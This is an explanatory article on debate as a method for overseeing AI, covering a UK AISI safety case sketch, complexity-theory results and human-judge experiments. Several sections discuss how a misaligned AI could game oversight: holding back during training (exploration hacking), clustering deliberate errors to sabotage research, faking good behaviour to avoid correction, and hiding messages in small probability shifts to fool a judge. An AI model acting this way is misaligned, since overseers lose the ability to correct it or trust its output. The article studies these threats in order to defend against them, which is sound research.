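**The system keeps behaving this way in use.** The company continues training while the system is in use, putting every answer and action through debate and updating the system at regular intervals, so the pressure towards honesty never stops. It would have to show that updates come often enough and reach every copy. This claim has the simplest argument of the four, but it works only where the company can tolerate a few mistakes before the next update. If one bad action could be catastrophic, the correction would come too late. The company would then need assurance that the system wasn't behaving well during training just to avoid being changed, and nobody can yet give that assurance.

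**Being right most of the time is safe enough.** Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that every remaining error does as much harm as it could. The company must then show that successful sabotage takes at least a certain number of bad actions, and that the agent is very unlikely to manage that many in one run. Experts would estimate the number through threat modelling, which means working out how an attack might go. The number could fall if the system improves in use and learns to do the same damage in fewer steps. The system could also mislead people over months with statements that are all technically true. Buhl and colleagues work through only sabotage by false papers. Smuggling out harmful code, escaping from the data centre, and the copy of the agent that talks to developers would each need a similar argument.

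They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. The weaknesses are still useful for their purpose, because each is a candidate for research funding.

### What an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means

The fourth claim has a rough mathematical form. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the total loss would be at most on the order of ρk√T + ρεT, where ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause, k is the number of steps before the next update, T is the total number of steps, and ε is the rate of errors that training never removes. The first term is the loss from correcting the system late, and it grows more slowly than T. The second is the loss from the remaining errors, and it grows in proportion to T. If ε is 1 in 1,000, a million steps produce about a thousand errors, each counted as a loss of ρ. The company can accept this if ρ is small.

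Standard learning theory treats the errors as random. Suppose that a model makes one error per 1,000 actions on average, that each run has 1,000 actions, and that sabotage takes five errors in one run. If errors are random and independent, about one run in 270 has five or more. Even those would probably be unrelated slips, such as a wrong unit or a misread table, and would not add up to a convincing false result. But a model that chooses where its errors fall can work faultlessly for nine runs and make ten errors in the tenth, all supporting the same false conclusion, and its error rate over the ten runs is still 1 in 1,000. The sketch therefore needs the runs to be isolated from one another, so that the system can't avoid errors in some runs and concentrate them in another.

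Repeated checking has the same problem. The company in the sketch puts each finished paper through several debates and uses it only if it passes them all. If each debate misses a false paper one time in 1,000, independently of the others, two debates will both miss it one time in a million. But if the paper relies on a blind spot that all the debates share, extra debates won't help catch it.

So the company needs more than a guarantee about the size of ε. AISI asked how to also ensure that the remaining errors have no pattern that a system could use against people. Even a system that made no errors might be a problem, because a research task usually has many acceptable answers, and a misaligned system could always choose a correct one that it could exploit later. The team calls the remedy unexploitable search, which means randomizing the choice among good answers in a way that prevents this.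 Nobody has a method that works for ordinary language and code.

### How a blank box became a set of research questions

Exploration hacking is an example of how the plan works in practice. Buhl and colleagues had only early ideas for an exploration guarantee. One was to keep one debater, Alice, fixed while training her opponent, Bob, for longer. If Alice's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she was not holding back. Another was to sample many attempts from a model that people already trust and keep the best, to estimate how much improvement a well-behaved system should have found.

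The Alignment Project's research agenda turns these ideas into projects. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* asks whether exploration hacking happens in practice and how to detect and prevent it. It suggests deliberately training a model to do it, so that researchers can test remedies on that model. It also asks whether standard techniques that push a model to vary its behaviour would prevent the problem without making training much slower. It includes the two ideas from the sketch, nearly unchanged.

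A reinforcement learning researcher could start on any of these problems without having an opinion about debate. They would need a model, a task with a clear reward, and a way to tell whether the model is underperforming on purpose. Debate is only the motivation for the work, since a debater that hides a counterargument may let a false claim win.

A learning theorist would see the same gap as a question about whether training converges. The usual convergence proofs assume a convex problem, roughly one with a single valley, where going downhill always leads to the bottom. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* notes that proofs about debate hold only if training has converged well enough, and asks whether learning theory can detect when a model is stuck at a local minimum, a valley that isn't the lowest. It also asks for a learning rate that would guarantee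 convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy. Restating the problem this way gives learning theorists legitimate mathematical questions they can understand, but those questions are nearly as hard as the original problem.

Other fields have their own lists of problems. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, UK AISI asks for guarantees about oversight methods and for proofs that some of them can't work. One question on the Alignment Project's game theory page is whether debate has different equilibria if researchers model limited reasoning as something other than limited computation. The Alignment Project also asks benchmark builders for realistic problems on which larger models do no better than small ones, or do worse, since ordinary progress won't solve those.

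UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to go straight to their own field and skip the rest. It also warns that some fields are described in much more detail than others, mostly because the team and its collaborators had worked on them, and that the amount of detail doesn't reflect a field's importance. A newcomer to a field with little detail would still have to do some of the work of dividing it into problems.

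### Systematic human error

The team claimed that most of its questions were "parallelizable and modular", meaning that researchers could understand them without the full safety case and solve them without waiting for progress elsewhere. The reinforcement learning projects fit this description well, but a reader of the agenda doubted that the questions about systematic human error did.

Random mistakes by judges should average out over a long training run, but systematic ones do not, and a debater can learn to exploit them. The reader pointed out that if you model people in enough detail, every error looks systematic. A full account of when human judgement goes wrong would then have to cover what people really want and how they fail to recognise it, which is most of the alignment problem. That makes systematic error too big a notion to define first and apply afterwards. The reader thought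 researchers should study how to build the notion up safely from rougher ones, or get it from other things models have learned.

Irving replied that the team did not need a full account. It could start with a procedure that consults people and assume that they are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the questions. Researchers would then change the debate to detect whether errors in the worst possible places could flip the answer. If such errors could, the system would report uncertainty. He conceded that this approach still requires a big assumption about people, though a weaker one than assuming that their errors are unbiased. He said it led to specific ideas for changing the protocol.

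UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a debate in which Alice argues for a claim and Bob may overrule the human judge on a limited share of questions, say 1 in 1,000. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives any set of errors of that size, so nobody has to know which human judgements are wrong.

The difficulty is that the share of questions people get wrong depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on 1 in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet, but debaters trained to win may end up asking very strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that thousandth. The judge would then be wrong almost every time, even though the assumption about people was true. Researchers can instead measure errors on the questions that debaters actually ask, which they can observe, but then they have to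 assume that people are reliable on questions no one has asked before.

Another reader asked how anyone could find ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known answer. The respondent suggested in the comments that larger teams with more expertise and time could provide better answers to check against for at least some questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. This sets ε by usefulness rather than safety, and the respondent admitted that it "isn't amazing". Experiments can also overstate how well human judges oversee models. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight methods succeeding. They found that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models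 improve.

The published questions for psychologists are more modest. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether training works better if it gives more weight to confident judges, pools several judges' opinions or lets judges talk to each other first. It also asks whether giving judges more time to think is worth collecting less data, and whether people ignore their AI assistants or follow them uncritically. A psychology laboratory could answer any of these questions in a year or two. The answers would improve the judging, but they would not show how often people go wrong when a much more capable system chooses the questions.

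Irving's reply therefore answers part of the objection by replacing a vague and possibly endless subject with an assumption that people can state and argue about. But it does not make the problem modular. The team wants an assumption about human error that is plausible in advance, that experiments can test and that theorists can build a protocol around. Psychologists and theorists would have to work together to find one, because psychologists can't tell which measurements are needed without the theorists, who in turn need help judging which assumptions are realistic. In another forum comment, Irving called human bias "a big issue" because it can make even the exhaustive procedure unsafe, in which case a perfect proof that debate imitates the procedure would not help.

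### Putting the answers back together

Dividing the problem is useful only if someone can later combine the solutions. In an October 2025 talk to researchers from many fields, which Edmund Lau later wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Irving described two worlds that alignment researchers might be in. In Basinland, training tends to pull a system towards good behaviour if it starts close enough, and several partial solutions together can do what none could alone. In Adversaria, a capable system finds any gap between what people specified and what they meant. One weakness can then make the whole approach fail, and partial solutions may do harm by making people feel safe. Irving said nobody knows which world this is. The team's plan suits Basinland much better, because in Adversaria answers to nine questions out of ten might be worth very little.

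The sketch also relies on combining arguments. Buhl and colleagues hoped that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each was flawed. A year later, *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau, Irving and others, explained how this could go wrong. It gives the example of ten papers by AI research agents, each with evidence that the next model is not plotting against its developers. Treated as independent evidence, the ten papers are very reassuring. But if they all assume the same theory of how models behave, and that theory is wrong, they fail together, and the overall assessment can be badly wrong even if each paper is otherwise sound.

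They are writing about research done by AI agents, and they expect the problem to be worse there because copies of one model share training and habits. Specialists from a dozen fields in several countries should make more varied mistakes, which is a good argument for a broad grant programme. But these specialists will still share some assumptions if their questions all come from one agenda. Someone also has to judge how the results bear on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing forms of debate can help, because none has a good way of weighing related evidence. That job stays with whoever is responsible for the whole safety case, so a government team that gives out parts of the work still needs people who understand all of them.

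The division also has to include the right parts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers for borrowing the safety case from industries with dangerous machinery but using it differently. Those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to keep attention on possible harms, whereas AI researchers have tended to use it to justify a system they have already built. This is a little unfair to the debate sketch, which describes a system that does not exist yet and is meant for planning research. But the point about harms matters for the grants. The sketch includes a claim, to be supported by expert advice, that the company has found every relevant threat. If the experts miss a threat, the diagram will not show a gap, so nobody will write a research question about it.

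### If debate fails

The reader who raised human error did not expect debate to work but welcomed the agenda because many of its problems would also matter under other approaches. Irving agreed that this was important. Pfau had made a similar claim in his talk. He hoped that someone could replace debate with a different oversight method and find that the same problems remained.

Much of the list would remain useful even if debate failed. Theorems about obfuscated arguments or about the accuracy that one debater needs would lose most of their use, but ways to detect exploration hacking would still be useful, since any system that learns from rewards might hold back. Methods for finding the situations in which a model would misbehave would also remain useful, as would studies of how people judge experts who know more than they do. Irving said that writing the sketch had made him think exploration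 hacking might be a larger share of the whole problem than he had supposed, which he found encouraging because it might be solvable.

Pfau's claim covers the failure of debate, but not the failure of scalable oversight altogether. Buhl and colleagues point out that an exploration guarantee is much more useful if people trust the reward. With a bad reward, a system that tries everything may only get better at earning the wrong thing. Debate was meant to supply a reward that people could trust, so any replacement would have to do the same.

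Irving told the conference that there was a real chance none of the funded research would work. Researchers had no widely accepted argument that alignment was either easy or hard. Good evidence that it was hard would help governments decide which systems to allow into use and how much time the remaining work needs. Complexity theorists already value results showing that a problem is hard, but the institute would have to make clear to researchers running experimental projects on short grants that it wants to hear about failures.

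## How far the theory of debate has come

Theorists study debate through computational complexity, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. They ask which problems a weak judge could settle by watching two strong debaters, and which rules make honesty the winning strategy. The first answer, from 2018, was very encouraging but assumed debaters that nobody can build. In most later work, theorists try to use weaker assumptions.

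### What a weak judge can settle

Irving, Christiano and Amodei modelled the judge as a program that runs in polynomial time, the usual stand-in for a feasible amount of work. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or cube. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A few hundred bits of memory have so many possible states that a computation could run for longer than the age of the universe without repeating one.

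A single honest helper already gives the judge some of this power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a long logical formula. Finding values that make the formula true can take a very long search, but a helper who has found them can show them to the judge, who can check them quickly. If an opponent also takes part, the judge can decide claims of the form "Alice has a move that works whatever Bob replies". Each further exchange lets the judge decide claims with one more layer of this kind, and with a polynomial number of exchanges the judge can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

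*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof. Suppose Alice claims that a computation of 2^100 steps ends in "yes". Nobody can read it through, so she states what the computer's memory holds halfway. Her claim now has two parts: the first half of the computation leads to that state, and the second half leads from there to "yes". If the correct answer is "no", at least one part is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then states what the memory holds halfway through that part, and they continue in the same way. After 100 rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

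*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of all-powerful provers arguing before a limited checker to a 1981 paper. The 2018 paper's contribution was to propose this game as a way of training AI.

Bob has the hard part, because he has to know which half is false in a computation that nobody could run. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Lechner and colleagues argue that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the hardest cases of such problems, and that its advantage over people will probably come from what it has learned about the world. If so, the 2018 theorem is good evidence that the game has the right structure, but little evidence about which questions real debaters could settle.

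### Debaters with limited computing power

In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras replaced the unlimited debaters with ones that run in polynomial time. They called the result doubly-efficient debate because the debaters and the judge both do a feasible amount of work. They also treated human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions, so a step in the computation can be, for example, asking a person whether a paragraph is clear.

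People don't always give the same answer twice, and one version of the protocol allows for this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes it. Alice claims that a long procedure would end in "yes" at least two-thirds of the time. For each bit in the procedure, she states the probability that it is 1. Both debaters then supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine the bit, so neither debater can control the result. Bob may stop at any step and object that Alice's probability is wrong. The judge then samples human judgement on that step alone and compares the average with Alice's figure. If Bob never objects, Alice's answer stands.

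The number of human answers the judge needs depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to small shifts in human judgement, not on the length of the procedure. Even in an easy case, the formula gives millions of answers for one disputed step. Constants in proofs of this kind are usually much larger than necessary, so the result is useful for showing how the work grows rather than for estimating how much work a debate would take.

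Doubly-efficient debate also requires Alice to write out her whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares this to requiring a programmer to document how and why every part of a large program works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. In recursive debate, Alice splits a claim into parts and the debaters examine only one of them, so the programmer would have to explain only the function that Bob questioned. Doubly-efficient debate gives up this advantage because recursive debate had run into a serious problem.

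### The flaw that neither debater can find

Beth Barnes found the problem at OpenAI, in experiments of the kind that Irving and Askell had called for in 2019. In these experiments, which Irving described to 80,000 Hours, people debated the answer to a physics problem before a judge who didn't know it. Each time Barnes found a way for a debater to win dishonestly, she changed the rules to prevent it and ran more debates. She quickly fixed several flaws this way, but then found one she couldn't fix.

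In 2020, Barnes published a finding called the obfuscated arguments problem. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right. The honest debater might suspect a mistake somewhere in it but could not say where. The dishonest debater didn't know where it was either, but could tell the judge that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point it out.

A dishonest debater can, with little computation, split a false claim into subclaims so that at least one is false but neither debater has the computing power to find it. The honest debater can then win only by solving an intractable problem, even if both debaters know the original claim is false.

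Prime numbers provide a clear example. A computer can quickly test whether a number is prime. But if the number is the product of two very large primes, nobody knows a fast way to find those primes, and the RSA encryption system relies on this. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters have run the test, so they know she is lying. Bob has to choose an interval to challenge, but to choose well he would have to factor the number. If he guesses, he will almost certainly choose an interval without a factor, and from then on everything Alice says is true.

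This is a harder form of the black swan problem from Irving's 2019 slides. Irving thinks the same problem may affect amplification and every other form of scalable oversight once models are too capable for people to supervise reliably. A model rewarded for convincing people may be good at finding evidence for a claim and bad at finding the evidence against it.

### Prover-estimator debate, move by move

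Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025, is the main attempt to deal with obfuscated arguments. The Alignment Team built its safety case sketch around an early version of it. The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, one of its conditions. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026.

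Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He is now the estimator, who only says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show where his estimates are wrong. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives the probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice gets a small reward if it matches her answer.
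2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims. Both debaters have agreed in advance on a rule that gives the truth of the claim once the truth of the subclaims is known.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. A random draw picks one combination, and the rule turns it into a verdict on the claim.
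4. Alice compares this verdict with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. She gains the difference if he was wrong in the direction she named, and loses it if he was wrong in the other direction. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine next. Bob has already given a probability for it, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. After d rounds of splitting, the human judge answers the question that remains. Alice gains or loses the difference between the judge's answer and Bob's probability.

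The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the last step counts most. If Bob gives a false estimate at the start, he can keep his later estimates consistent with it until the judge contradicts him, or start telling the truth and contradict himself. Either way, Alice wins back more than she has lost if she has been honest throughout.

A dishonest Alice has a harder time in this game than in the older one. She earns money from Bob's mistakes only if she can tell which way he is mistaken, and she can't tell if her argument is so tangled that she can't find the flaw herself.

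Bob also no longer makes counterarguments, which were central to the 2018 game. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope someone will find a protocol with both features.

### What stability means

An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if small errors in Bob's estimates don't greatly change the verdict. The number ρ measures how sensitive the verdict is to such errors, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. (In the safety case sketch, the same letter stood for the largest loss from one decision.) If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being flipped between true and false, the probability that the verdict changes must be at most ρ times ε.

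Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds do. To overturn that majority, someone would have to discredit a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If they chose these at random, each favourable study would have a 1/4 probability of being discredited, while the majority would be overturned with probability 1. That is four times as high, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

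A mathematical proof, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong, so a proof with 100 steps has a ρ of 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the debaters could write the mathematics in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and debate only the claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### What Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved

The first half of their theorem is about an honest Alice. If she can answer every question that comes up in her own breakdown of the claim, and the breakdown is stable, her average payoff on that question is at least 1/ρ^(d+1). This holds against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power.

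The second half is that for any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to that same amount multiplied by the share of questions she gets right, plus a small margin η. So an Alice who is right nine times in ten can get only about nine-tenths of what a perfectly honest one can. If ρ is 4 and d is 3, the honest payoff is 1/256, and being wrong on a tenth of the questions lowers Alice's payoff by about 0.0004. The margin has to be smaller than this for training to reward honesty, and the bound on Bob's work grows with the square of 1/η.

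Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the two halves to derive a result about Stackelberg equilibria, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other gives the best possible response to it. If Alice commits first and the conditions hold on nearly all questions, she answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error rate. Developers could try to approximate this equilibrium by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

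Alice needs to find a stable breakdown and know the answers to all its parts, while Bob only needs estimates good enough that Alice, on average, can't distinguish them from the truth. The theorem limits how much more computing power Bob needs than Alice, but it only proves that such a Bob exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him in their proof by correcting his estimates wherever Alice could beat them, and each correction requires the true answers, which nobody could compute in a feasible time. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a Bob who is about as good.

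The second half of the theorem, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice, does not need stability. If Alice has a correct argument but no stable way of making it, she may lose, which makes the system less useful but no less honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this is the right way for it to fail. The guarantee is an average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice can still mislead the judge on a particular one.

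### A hundred subclaims and one mistake

Suppose a claim is true only if all 100 of its subclaims are true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. In the older game, Bob has to pick one, so he finds the mistake in about one debate in 100, and Alice wins the rest. In prover-estimator debate, he can instead give every subclaim a probability of 0.99. If the subclaims were independent, the probability that all of them are true would be 0.99^100, or about 0.37. So Alice no longer wins just because Bob can't find the mistake.

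But the protocol does not assume that the subclaims are independent, and Bob would be wise not to assume it here either. Suppose he knows from a quick test that the whole claim is false, as he would in the prime number example, and so gives it a probability of zero. If he then treats the subclaims as independent, all of them come out true in 37 draws out of 100, and Alice can say that zero was too low and collect the difference.

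Bob does better to spread his probability evenly over the 100 combinations that contain exactly one false subclaim. Each subclaim still gets 0.99, but one is now always false, which agrees with his estimate of zero for the whole claim. Alice then has to choose a subclaim. If she chooses at random and says 0.99 is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average she gains nothing.

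Now suppose that all 100 subclaims are true, and Bob lies by giving the same estimates. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, he is wrong by only 0.01. With ρ = 4 and one round of splitting, an honest Alice should earn 1/16, or about 0.06, but she earns only 0.01 against this Bob. The protocol rewards her correct argument too little because the argument is not stable. The theorem applies if ρ = 100, but it then guarantees her only 1/10,000.

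Bob would also need an impossible amount of computing power to be sure of playing well. A hundred subclaims have 2^100 combinations, and the bound on his work contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about 10^90 here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that q is small and fixed. Alice could instead split the claim in two and keep splitting each part in two, which would give her up to 128 parts after seven rounds. Because q is then 2, the factor is only 64. But each two-way split has a ρ of 2, and over seven rounds the ρ values multiply to 128, so the argument is no more stable than before.

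### A simpler game and a proof of its limits

Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen have since designed a game that handles the same class of problems without Bob's estimates. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob may object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he can calculate from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there.

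In their example, a claim depends on whether most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that two-thirds do and she is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she relies on must be bad, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a bad one at random. If she says that only 50 support the claim, a single bad paper would overturn it, and Bob can win by pointing this out.

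With a sensitivity of ρ and d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching a lie. Three levels of papers like these would give him at least a 1 in 64 chance per debate, so the debaters would have to repeat the debate a few hundred times to be fairly sure of catching a lie. Checking everything at the bottom level would mean looking at about 970,000 items.

The new game also has stronger guarantees, which hold for every question and not just on average. Honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is each debater's best choice whatever the other does, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training much more stable. Alice still needs a stable breakdown with parts she can answer.

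Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such protocol must ask the human on the order of ρ^d questions. For the claim with 100 necessary parts, being right 90 per cent of the time takes at least 80 questions. This holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge.

Li and colleagues see two possible ways past this limit. Bob might exploit Alice's limited computing power, or theorists might find a way to stop treating human judgement as a black box. Classical results on interactive proofs gain a great deal from opening the black box, but for human judgement this would mean something like reading the code in a person's head. In Hilton's series, Irving and Simon Marshall had already advised debate theorists against proofs that open the box.

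Li and colleagues also discuss a 2026 protocol by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that uses only one prover. It works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong, or if those answers have a special algebraic structure. The first condition is a special case of stability, so dropping the second debater doesn't remove the need for stability.

Despite these theorems, Irving said of obfuscated arguments in his 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a year after publishing prover-estimator debate, "We don't have a good solution to this problem". Brown-Cohen and colleagues also claim only to mitigate it. Their protocol protects against obfuscated arguments by not relying on unstable ones, and nobody knows how many of the important questions about advanced AI have stable arguments. If an AI system's safety depends on every one of a long list of conditions,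 the argument for it is more like a proof, where one error can undermine the conclusion, than a survey of drug studies.

### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time*, from February 2026, is about how much human attention debate requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict. They found that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

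The method is a form of cross-examination. Alice writes out an entire computation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, and gives the value at every gate. Bob points to one gate where her value doesn't follow from that gate's inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then checks the gate's value against its two inputs. In a circuit of a million gates, the pointer takes about 20 bits and the three values take one bit each.

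The bound depends on the size of the circuit, so their claim that a million-bit question would need only about 20 such queries, however complex the problem, is slightly too simple. A circuit with a trillion gates would need about 43. Even so, the judge's work grows very little when the computation becomes a million times larger. They also proved that any problem whose answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question requires at least about 20 queries, so the bound can't be improved much. Letting the judge choose queries at random makes little difference.

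Li and colleagues give a higher count, saying that the questions can run into the hundreds or thousands, because they include every question that Bob and the judge together ask of human judgement, even those Bob needs to find the mistake. In the cross-examination result, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob already knows where the mistake is and the judge only has to look there. The judge therefore needs little time only if the debaters can find the mistake themselves, and obfuscated arguments are a problem because debaters often can't. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power among their open problems.

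Their paper is also relevant to complexity theorists who don't care about AI. Proving that a suitable problem needs just slightly more queries than the known minimum would show that it also needs larger circuits than anyone has been able to prove for an explicit problem of this kind. That would be a breakthrough on an old question in the field.

### When the judge is wrong

The guarantees for debate take human judgement as the standard of truth, so they give no protection when people are wrong. The Alignment Team's proposal to let Bob overrule the judge on a small share of questions is promising, but the protocols of 2025 and 2026 don't include it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want future protocols to protect against systematic human error.

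Stability partly limits the effect of human errors. If human answers at the bottom are each wrong with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and ρ is 4 over three levels, applying the definition three times shows that the final answer is wrong with a probability of at most 4³ in 1,000, or 6.4 per cent. But this limit holds only if each answer has that small chance of being wrong, and a debater who can steer the discussion towards questions that people get wrong can raise that chance.

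Lechner and colleagues found a further problem, which arises in training. Most theorists ask how debaters should play once they know how the judge decides, while Lechner and colleagues ask how debaters could learn this. In their model, questions arrive one after another. The debaters propose an answer to each, argue about it, and receive the judge's verdict on that debate, but they never learn the true answer.

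With ordinary feedback, a learner who gets 100 wrong labels makes roughly 100 extra mistakes, but debaters can do much worse. Lechner and colleagues proved that for any fixed number m, there are learning problems on which the debaters need make only m mistakes if the judge is always right, but k wrong verdicts force them into a number of mistakes proportional to m times k. If m is 20, a judge who errs on 1 per cent of debates could leave the debaters wrong on 20 per cent of questions, give or take a constant factor. The proof doesn't show that such problems are typical, but because they exist, nobody can assume that a 1 per cent error rate in judging will give a 1 per cent error rate in the trained system.

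They also found problems that competing debaters can't learn at all but cooperating debaters learn after a few mistakes. This is interesting for learning theory, but it is hard to see how it would help with oversight. The cooperating debaters in the model share the goal of finding the truth, and developers use debate because they can't be sure their systems have that goal.

### Honest arguments with a hidden purpose

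Even if the judge is always right and both debaters are honest, Alice can still choose among many true arguments, and she may choose with some other purpose in mind. If the question is whether a drug works, she could win with studies that also make one manufacturer look good.

A debater could hide information in the way it splits a claim, and the theorem by Brown-Cohen and colleagues does not prevent this. They therefore cite Pfau and Irving's work on unexploitable search, which aims to remove the debater's freedom to choose the split by randomising the choice.

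Holland and colleagues examined the problem in doubly-efficient debate. The judge accepts Alice's stated probabilities if they are close enough to the truth, so Alice can shift each one slightly up or down without losing, and the directions of the shifts can encode a hidden message. In the researchers' model, the amount of information grows with the square of the shift size and in proportion to the number of rounds. Many very small shifts can therefore reveal a lot while barely affecting Alice's chance of winning.

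As a partial remedy, they let Bob look for discrepancies that persist over many rounds, as well as check each round on its own. This leaves less room for the bias but makes more work for the judge. It works against the trick they studied but doesn't guarantee that a transcript is free of hidden messages. It is also far from unexploitable search, where the choice might be between two research plans or two pieces of software. A judge can compare a probability with the average of many samples, but there is no such average for a research plan.

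### Who writes the theory

Debate theory began in a company, and Brown-Cohen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has been central to it since. Brown-Cohen co-authored the work on doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate, and how much a judge must read, as well as the game that Li and colleagues designed. Piliouras, also at Google DeepMind, worked on the first three. Irving was still at Google DeepMind when doubly-efficient debate appeared.

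The institute's direct part in the theorems is smaller. Irving was at the institute for most of the work on prover-estimator debate and for the query results, which he wrote with Marshall, his colleague there. The corrected version of the prover-estimator paper lists Irving's affiliation as Resolution and notes that he did the work at the institute. The new game, the learning results and the study of hidden messages have no institute authors. The team's most distinctive contributions are the proposals on human error and unexploitable search, which mostly state problems well but don't solve them.

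Universities have become much more important. Ilan Newman of Haifa and Mario Szegedy of Rutgers joined the query work, and one of its proofs uses a theorem Newman published in 1991. Chen is at Berkeley, and Li and Xun are at the University of Texas at Austin. Lechner and colleagues are at Canadian universities and research institutes. Holland and colleagues work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, which is the second state body to contribute.

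Outside specialists have corrected the Alignment Team's main theorem, replaced its main protocol with a simpler one and shown the limits of the approach, which is roughly what the team had hoped for. But not all of this work depended on the institute's money. Li acknowledges a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving to Scott Aaronson, and Xun acknowledges support from the US National Science Foundation.

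This line of research still draws on the knowledge of people who no longer work on debate full time. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues thank Barnes, among others, for asking hard questions about the stability requirement.

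## What experiments on oversight have found

The theorems about debate depend on assumptions about judges, arguments and training, and only experiments can show how closely real people and models meet them.

### Three ways to test an alignment method

In May 2025 UK AISI proposed three experimental designs for learning about future AI systems from present ones. In one, called sandwiching, a non-expert works with an AI model, and researchers check whether the pair does as well as an expert. The model's ability lies between that of the two people, which gives the design its name. Researchers can use the expert's answers to tell whether the oversight method led the non-expert to the right ones. The team cautioned that oversight may work best on tasks that people can check, so a method could pass every test of this kind and still fail on harder tasks.

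The team also proposed testing the assumptions behind a safety case. Suppose that, in theory, debate will keep working on problems beyond human ability as long as the arguments are stable. Researchers can test that stability without a superhuman model or task by making small changes to debates between today's models and measuring how often the verdict changes.

In the remaining design, two groups compete. One trains a flaw into a model, using any data and methods it likes within a limit on computing power. The other applies an alignment method without knowing what the first group did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour is left. A model with a planted flaw is called a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of people.

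Researchers have since carried out partial versions of all three. Academics have had non-experts judge AI debaters, though without a group of experts for comparison. Researchers outside the institute have tested one of the claims that the debate safety case relies on. Two researchers at the institute have planted flaws in models and tried to remove them, but they did both jobs themselves.

### Debate with human judges

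Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment with non-experts and describe it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Most of them work at universities and research institutes in Argentina and Europe. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from each pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges recruited online chose the statement they thought was true before reading the debate and again afterwards. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

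They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for a statement that may be true or false and the judge can question it. They also repeated the debates with AI judges.

| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% |
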